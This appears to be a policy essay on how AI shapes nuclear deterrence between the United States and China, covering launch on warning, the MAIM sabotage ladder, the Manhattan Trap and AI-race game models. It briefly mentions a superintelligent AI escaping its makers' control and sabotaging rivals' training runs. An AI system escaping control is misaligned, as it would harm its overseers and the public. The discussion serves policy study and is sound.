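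Fear of AI can't have started China's nuclear build-up, because analysts found the new silo fields in satellite photographs in 2021, before the present wave of AI. According to the Jamestown Foundation, Chinese experts had also worried for years about non-nuclear threats to the arsenal. American missile defence gives them another reason to want more missiles. The Chinese government doesn't mention AI as the reason. In a policy paper of November 2025, it said it keeps its forces "at the minimum level required for national security" and would never use nuclear weapons first.

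AI is more convincing as a reason for China to keep expanding its arsenal. A government that thinks 620 warheads may not be enough against future sensors has little reason to accept a limit at 620 or even 1,000. The New York Times similarly concludes that fear of American AI could make China less willing to limit its arsenal, which is still far smaller than those of its rivals.

### More warheads and more hiding places

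Building more warheads is the simplest way to protect a deterrent, but it becomes expensive as the attacker improves. A state that wants 30 warheads to survive an attack that destroys 95 percent of its arsenal needs 600. If AI raises the share destroyed to 98 percent, the state needs 1,500, and at 99 percent it needs 3,000.

Empty silos are a cheaper way to use up the attacker's warheads. If only a third of China's 320 silos hold missiles and an attacker can't tell which, it has to hit all of them. Aiming two warheads at each silo would take 640, more than a third of the number the United States has deployed. Even if each warhead had a 90 percent chance of destroying its silo, about three silos would survive, and one of those would probably hold a missile.

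A larger arsenal also frightens the other side. The United States can't easily tell whether China wants 1,000 warheads to survive an attack or to threaten one, and it has to plan for Russia as well. Perry World House (2026) reports that American worries about China's build-up helped block an extension of New START, the last treaty limiting American and Russian nuclear forces. France is adding warheads too. An AI lead meant to make the United States safer could therefore leave it facing more nuclear weapons.

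Dispersal makes weapons harder to find without adding more of them. A government can keep more submarines at sea and more launchers away from their garrisons. Chinese analysts cited by the Jamestown Foundation recommend similar precautions for computer networks, including more backups and a layout that is harder to map. But scattered crews are harder to supervise, and an accident or theft is more likely on a road than inside a guarded base. If launchers leave their garrisons for safety during a crisis, a rival could also think they are about to fire. A government that expects its launchers to be attacked as soon as they move has a reason to move them early, which could escalate a crisis that was not yet serious.

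### Firing sooner and letting more people decide

Launch on warning protects missiles that cannot be hidden. Al Bayan says Chinese leaders must either adopt it or risk losing their whole arsenal, but that overstates the problem as long as some submarines and launchers would survive an attack. The Pentagon has said for several years that China is moving towards launch on warning for its silos.

The danger is that a rival mistakes a false alarm for an attack and launches its missiles. Suppose a warning system produces one serious false alarm every ten years, and officers who have 15 minutes to check each alarm recognise 99 percent of the false ones. The chance of a mistaken launch is then 0.1 percent a year, or about 3 percent over 30 years. If they have only five minutes and recognise 90 percent, the chance rises to 1 percent a year, or about 26 percent over 30 years. This risk falls on the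 state whose AI made the rival afraid, because its cities are the target. A better American ability to find Chinese missiles could make a mistaken Chinese attack on the United States more likely, even if no American president intended to use it.

AI could also reduce false alarms by checking the data faster. But Philip Reiner of the Institute for Security and Technology told the New York Times that although nobody is handing launch decisions to AI, it will now shape all the information behind them. If an AI system wrongly confirmed an attack, officers with only five minutes might have no other way to check.

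Goldstein and Salib suggest protecting against an attack on the leadership by giving more officers the authority to launch, but this brings a similar danger. If 20 commanders each had a 1 in 10,000 chance per year of launching wrongly, the chance of at least one wrongful launch would be about 0.2 percent a year, or 6 percent over 30 years. Delegation would be a particularly large change for China, whose Communist Party keeps tight control over the armed forces.

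### Mutual Assured AI Malfunction

A rival could also try to stop the AI before it becomes a threat. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang call this Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM) and present it as a form of deterrence like mutual assured destruction. In their account, any state that makes an aggressive bid for AI dominance should expect its rivals to sabotage the project, and this expectation should deter states from trying.

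Hendrycks and colleagues describe a series of increasingly violent steps that a rival could take against a state's AI project. The rival would start with espionage to learn how far the project had got. It could then sabotage the project covertly, by recruiting insiders or by hacking the training process so that the finished model works badly. If that failed, it could openly attack the data centres' power or cooling, then bomb the data centres themselves. The last steps would be threats against other targets and a wider war.

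"Superintelligence Strategy" argues that a rival would have good reason to sabotage a state's superintelligence project whether or not the project succeeded. A state that controlled a superintelligent AI could threaten its rivals' survival, and a state that lost control of one could endanger everyone. The paper calls the resulting deterrence Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM). It presents MAIM as a description of the present situation as well as a proposal, since the largest data centres are hard to hide and easy to damage.

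The strategy makes two demanding assumptions. The first is that a rival can recognise a dangerous project in time. A rival can see a huge data centre from space, but can't tell from a satellite photograph whether the computers inside are being used to answer customers' questions or to design a more capable AI. Suppose one large project in ten is really a bid for dominance, and a spy agency identifies 80 percent of those bids but also wrongly accuses 5 percent of the other projects. Then 36 percent of the projects it accuses would not be bids for dominance.

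The other assumption is that sabotage works for long enough to matter. A company can restart training from a saved copy, spread the work over several sites and repair a damaged power supply. The campaign against Iran is a discouraging precedent for saboteurs, since American and Israeli attempts to destroy its nuclear facilities and force it to give up the programme had not succeeded by the autumn of 2026, according to Perry World House. Data centres are easier to damage than centrifuges buried under a mountain, but copies of a model are much easier to move than centrifuges.

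Several critics accept that the problem is real but reject the solution. *Seeking stability in the competition for AI advantage* (Rehman, Mueller and Mazarr, 2025) is a RAND critique published soon after the proposal appeared. *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, another RAND critique, mainly objects that the threat isn't credible, that states have no clear threshold for when to attack, and that a world where great powers threaten preventive war over AI would be less stable than today's.

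The credibility objection is weaker for the lower steps than for the higher ones. Nuclear-armed states have suffered air raids, drone attacks and border incursions without using nuclear weapons, so a rival might well expect to survive hacking a training run. A nuclear threat would be hard to believe in defence of one data centre, but more believable in response to the bombing of dozens on American soil, especially if the American government thought its survival depended on the AI inside them. Both governments would then believe they were fighting for survival, and neither would have the usual advantage in resolve.

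Hendrycks and colleagues offer partial answers. They want states to agree in advance on the escalation ladder, so that a cyberattack on a data centre isn't mistaken for the start of a nuclear war. They would build data centres far from cities, so that an attack kills fewer people, and use inspections to show that a project isn't a bid for dominance. These measures would help against accidents and misunderstandings. But inspections require cooperation between states that are threatening to attack each other, and a state that is open about its project also reveals targets to its rival.

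IAPS's *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence* questions whether a rival would need to attack at all. If AI takes months or years to become superhuman, China would probably notice and have time to respond. Even a superintelligent AI would struggle to neutralise a nuclear deterrent before the rival realised what was happening. If that is right, protecting submarines and command networks would be a safer response than attacking data centres. That protection would substitute for an attack only if China's leaders trusted it.

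### The Manhattan Trap

Some Americans want a crash programme, modelled on the Manhattan Project, to build superintelligence before China does. *The Manhattan Trap* (Katzke and Futerman, 2024) argues that the reasons for such a programme are also reasons not to start one. The case for racing assumes that the first superintelligence would bring a decisive military advantage, even over nuclear-armed states, and that governments understand this. If China's government understands it, an American programme threatens China's survival, and attacking the programme becomes rational.

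They think the United States could escape this in only three ways. China might not realise what superintelligence means, but then it wouldn't be racing and the United States would have no need to hurry. The programme might stay secret, but that is unlikely given the electricity, chips and people it would need. Or China might expect to win, but that requires a race so close that the Americans would have no spare time for safety. Better security doesn't solve the problem either, because if Chinese spies can steal the research, the American lead disappears, and if they can't, China has more reason to attack.

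Katzke and Futerman add two dangers that don't involve China. An AI strong enough to defeat the world's armies could also threaten its makers if they lost control of it, and the few people controlling it could overpower their own democracy.

Katzke and Futerman's argument is conditional, and they don't claim that superintelligence would defeat a nuclear deterrent. If it wouldn't, there is much less reason to race, and China loses its reason for war. But the two governments may disagree about whether it would. The United States might pursue AI for economic reasons, sure that China's submarines were safe, while China's leaders believed the AI would find them. China would then still have the motive for war that Katzke and Futerman describe.

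They think both states could still avoid the race, because they see it as a trust dilemma, in which each state prefers restraint if it expects the other to show restraint too. In a prisoner's dilemma, each would do better by racing whatever the other did. In their example, each state gets 10 if both hold back and 1 if both race. If only one races, it gets 2 and the other gets 0. With these numbers, a state should hold back if it sees more than a 1 in 9 chance that its rival will do the same.

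That result depends heavily on the prize for racing alone. If the prize were worth 9 instead of 2, a state would need to be more than 50 percent confident that its rival would show restraint. At 10 or more, no amount of trust would make restraint clearly better. Writers who want a race generally think the prize is enormous, so they would reject a value of 2. Katzke and Futerman argue that the winner would probably not enjoy the prize, because of the risks of war, lost control and tyranny.

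*Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence* (Root, 2026) starts by modeling the United States and China as players in a prisoner's dilemma, in which cooperation would bring the most growth but both states end up sabotaging each other. Adding "wonder weapons" or preemptive strikes makes the game less stable. Cooperation becomes possible only when the model includes risks that build up for both sides, such as misuse or loss of control.

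### Would the danger of disaster slow the race?

Tan disputes even that hope. In his model, a disaster caused by AI harms both states equally, whichever of them caused it, so neither can protect itself by waiting. Let *V* be the value of winning, *I* the cost of deploying the AI, *D* the harm to each state if the AI goes wrong, and *p* the chance that it doesn't. If the winner takes everything, the two states receive

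first to deploy: *pV* − (1 − *p*)*D* − *I*

second: −(1 − *p*)*D*.

The difference is *pV* − *I*, which doesn't include *D*. A bigger disaster makes both outcomes worse by the same amount, so it gives neither state a new reason to wait.

Suppose winning is worth 100, deployment costs 10, the harm from a disaster is 1,000, and the AI has an even chance of working safely. The state that deploys first expects to lose 460 and its rival 500, so each prefers to deploy first, even though both would be far better off if neither deployed. With these numbers, states would deploy at a loss whenever winning was worth between 20 and 1,020. Tan calls this range the suicide region, and it widens as the possible disaster gets worse.

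A state's confidence in its own safety work makes matters even worse. If it thinks its AI is five percentage points more likely to work safely than its rival's, going first becomes worth 50 units more to that state. The states most afraid of a disaster could therefore race hardest.

Tan contrasts this with a nuclear standoff, in which the harm from retaliation raises the gain an attacker needs. He concludes that an AI race has no credible second strike to restrain it. This is partly right. A state can't plausibly threaten nuclear war to stop a rival from training a model, so its missiles do little to slow the race, though they may protect the state from the result. Tan assumes that the winner dominates the loser in every way, including militarily. But a loser whose nuclear-armed submarines still work could retaliate, so Tan is taking for granted that AI could neutralize them.

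The model also assumes that if one state waits, its rival is certain to deploy. In the example, waiting becomes the better choice if there is more than an 8 percent chance that the rival will then hold back too, leaving nobody with the AI. Tan mentions a model by Abraham, Kavner and Moon in which cooperation can be stable if the possible disaster is bad enough. He says the results differ because they model the choice before a race begins, while he models a race already under way. But a race under way can still slow down, and 8 percent is a low threshold for the chance that it will.

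Tan proposes two remedies. The first is for a state or company to deposit money that it would forfeit if it deployed an AI without a safety certificate. He admits that the full deposit, twice the cost of a global catastrophe, is impossible. The second is for the winner to promise the loser part of the prize, which in the example would have to be about 49.5 percent. The loser would also have to believe that a state with power over everyone would keep its promise, which is easier to believe if the loser still has nuclear weapons.

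### Preparing for the transition instead of attacking it

RAND's main alternative to both racing and sabotage is AGI Rideout. In nuclear strategy, to ride out an attack means to absorb it and still be able to respond. *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability* (Frelinger and Mueller, 2026) proposes that the United States prepare for AI in a similar way, by making its AI industry harder to disrupt and developing defences against new AI-enabled weapons as they appear. The strategy aims to ensure that losing a lead for a while would not be a disaster, rather than to win the race or slow it down.

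A government confident that it would survive a rival's AI breakthrough can wait to find out whether the breakthrough is real. This fits well with the Cold War record, since secure submarines did more than promises to make a surprise attack pointless.

AGI Rideout conflicts with MAIM because sabotage can deter a bid for dominance only if data centres are vulnerable, and Frelinger and Mueller want to protect them. If the American AI industry became very hard to damage while China still feared that its missiles could be destroyed, China would lose its less violent options and might rely more on launch on warning. AGI Rideout is therefore safest if China's deterrent is also secure. This is awkward for the American government, whose policy includes limiting the damage Chinese missiles could do.

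Sarah Kreps suggests a different way to reduce fear. In the collection that also includes Mueller's paper, she argues that the most dangerous time is a long period when nobody knows how close anyone is to AGI, so a faster and more open race might be safer. Miles Brundage replies that speed is the danger because companies and governments cut corners on safety (in Kreps and colleagues). Kreps's proposal also depends on openness, but the fastest developers have strong reasons to keep their methods secret.

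### Agreements after New START

New START expired in February 2026 with nothing to replace it. It had limited the United States and Russia to 1,550 deployed strategic warheads each, and China was never part of it. In May, a conference to review the Non-Proliferation Treaty, under which most countries have renounced nuclear weapons, ended without an agreed document.

Perry World House doubts that a treaty designed for two superpowers can be adapted for three, and sees more hope in agreements that cover both AI and nuclear weapons. It argues that governments already worry about AI, that much of the testing and many of the standards are public because private companies developed the technology, and that armed forces adopt AI slowly enough for an agreement to remain useful for years. The claim about slow adoption is reasonable for new hardware and procedures, but less so for secret software that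 could exploit data a state already collects.

Rivals have so far negotiated little about AI and nuclear weapons. In 2024, Xi and Joe Biden affirmed that humans should control the decision to use nuclear weapons, but no official talks on AI's role in such decisions followed. At the Shenzhen summit in November 2026, Donald Trump, Xi and Vladimir Putin announced a dialogue on reducing nuclear risks, Clubic reports. They did not discuss AI in nuclear weapons, according to 聯合新聞網.

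An agreement to limit AI itself would be harder to check. Jane Vaynman and Tristan Volpe, also writing in the RAND collection, place AI in a "dead zone" for arms control, because military and civilian systems are often identical and an inspector would have to see both military and commercial secrets. They propose that leading states and companies form a cartel that sets common standards, such as watermarks or separate hardware, to distinguish military AI from civilian AI. Companies might join to win government contracts or keep access to markets.

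Katzke and Futerman are more hopeful about inspection, because they expect a superintelligence project to be easy to distinguish from civilian AI and separate from the rest of the economy. That would be true of a secret government laboratory, but in 2026 the companies training the most advanced models also sell earlier ones to the public, often from the same data centres.

The United States would like to cap the number of Chinese warheads, but China fears American sensors, accurate missiles and interceptors. A cap on warheads alone would leave all of those in place and make each more dangerous to China. Beijing would have more reason to accept a limit if Washington also restricted something that threatens Chinese missiles, such as the number of interceptors in orbit, which other countries can count. Software that finds launchers in satellite images would be much harder to limit by agreement,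 because no inspector could confirm that every copy had been deleted.
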